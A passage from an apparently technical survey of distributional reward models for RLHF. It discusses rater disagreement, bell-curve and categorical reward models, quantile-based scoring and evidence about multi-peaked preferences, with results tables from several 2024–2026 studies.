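| Categorical, mixed | mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, mixed | 1% point | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution helped only when replies were scored by the low quantile. When replies were scored by the mean, both new models preferred harmful replies more often than the standard model did. The bell-curve model achieved part of the improvement, so that part requires only a predicted variance. The categorical model improved further, perhaps because it can represent two peaks or a long lower tail, but the experiment does not show which. The experiment measured the reward models' preferences and did not use the models to train a chatbot.

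Low-quantile scoring would not fix the problem in the student-aid example. The grant information is worth −1 to 80% of users, so its 1st percentile is −1, below the ordinary answer's 0. The rule avoids answers that some people dislike, even if others need them.

### Disagreement between real raters

Mixing two sets of instructions creates an unusually clear split. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied disagreement between people with the same instructions, using two public datasets. After the researchers set aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request, so most were not simple mistakes.

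They then tested whether reward models could tell disputed pairs from agreed ones. The detection score below is the chance that a model ranks a random disputed pair as more disputed than a random agreed pair, so guessing scores 0.5. Accuracy is how often the model agrees with the raters' choices.

| Model | MultiPref: detection | MultiPref: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy |
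|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.44 | 65% | 0.49 | 68% |
| Bell curve, 2023 loss | 0.55 | 53% | 0.57 | 57% |
| Bell curve, revised loss | 0.62 | 66% | 0.58 | 68% |
| Categorical, trained on ratings | – | – | 0.65 | 66% |

Bradley–Terry could not detect disputes. The bell-curve loss from 2023 was slightly better than guessing, but its accuracy fell sharply. The revised loss also uses ties and the strength of each preference, and allows the utilities of the two answers to be correlated. The categorical model learned from numerical ratings instead of choices. Even the best detection score was modest. These results support predicting a distribution, but suggest that simple choices contain too little information to learn one well.

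Fang and colleagues likewise found that a plain bell-curve model performed about as well as Bradley–Terry. They attribute this to an ambiguity in the model, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves the predicted choices unchanged. But the rescaling also leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, whether by mean or by quantile, so the ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation.

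Their remedy adds two coarse labels per answer, recording whether its quality exceeds a low and a high threshold. When a language model supplied these labels, the reward model trained on MultiPref reached 80.4% accuracy on one benchmark, compared with 73.2% for the plain bell curve and 71.7% for Bradley–Terry. On another benchmark it reached 58.2%, slightly below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%. The Bradley–Terry model did not receive the extra labels, so some of the gain may come from the added information about quality. When Fang and colleagues used the new model to pick the best of several answers, scoring by lower quantiles gave better results, as judged by a larger reward model. This supports the earlier finding about cautious scoring.

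### Do real ratings have several peaks?

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that the Bradley–Terry model can handle only single-peaked preferences. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that several methods fitted crowd-sourced choices poorly, and suggests that the likely cause is preferences with more than one peak.

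*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) found separated clusters in 28% of the repeated helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, and 43% of answers had ratings at least 2 points apart on a five-point scale.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each answer had only a few ratings. Suppose three raters' scores come from one single-peaked distribution, with probabilities of 5%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 5% for the five possible ratings. By chance alone, 24% of answers would have an unused rating somewhere between their lowest and highest, and 42% would have ratings at least 2 points apart. Both figures are close to those in the real data.

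Their reward model turns random noise into sampled scores, much as CARD does. It predicted several peaks for 63% of answers that had both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of answers whose ratings were at most 1 point apart. Its predictions therefore reflect disagreement among raters, but a second peak does not reliably indicate that they disagree.

The model's helpfulness predictions matched the raters' distributions more closely than did a single distribution used for every answer. Wang and colleagues did not compare the model with a separate bell curve for each answer, so the result does not show that allowing several peaks helped. When the model had to choose the best of several answers, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each answer's mean score raised accuracy by only 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points.

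### Telling lasting disagreement from noise

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot reveal why a group is split. Three very different populations can all choose each answer half the time:

| Population | Two raters disagree | One rater changes choice when asked again | Raters abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
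| Half always prefer a, half always prefer b | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same rater twice identifies the lasting split, and letting raters abstain identifies the indifference. If we code the choices as +1 and −1, the variance between raters' average choices is twice the difference between the first two columns. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data. The method assumes that a rater's repeated choices are independent once lasting preferences are accounted for, so a rater who remembers their first answer would appear more consistent than they are.

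*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) similarly proposes separating real differences in preference from measurement errors by checking whether raters stay consistent over time and when the wording or order changes. Without this check, a reward model that learned a wide distribution from inconsistent labels would treat careless rating as a difference in values.

Repeated questions can also reveal what kinds of raters there are. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, under certain assumptions. If rater types i have shares wᵢ and their own scores rᵢ, the probability of a choice is a mixture:

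P(a beats b) = Σᵢ wᵢ / (1 + exp(rᵢ(b) − rᵢ(a))).

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) starts from such a mixture and studies whether a model can infer a new person's scores from a few of their choices. Those choices would stand in for the missing covariate. In the student-aid example, one choice between the two answers would show whether a user needs the grant information.
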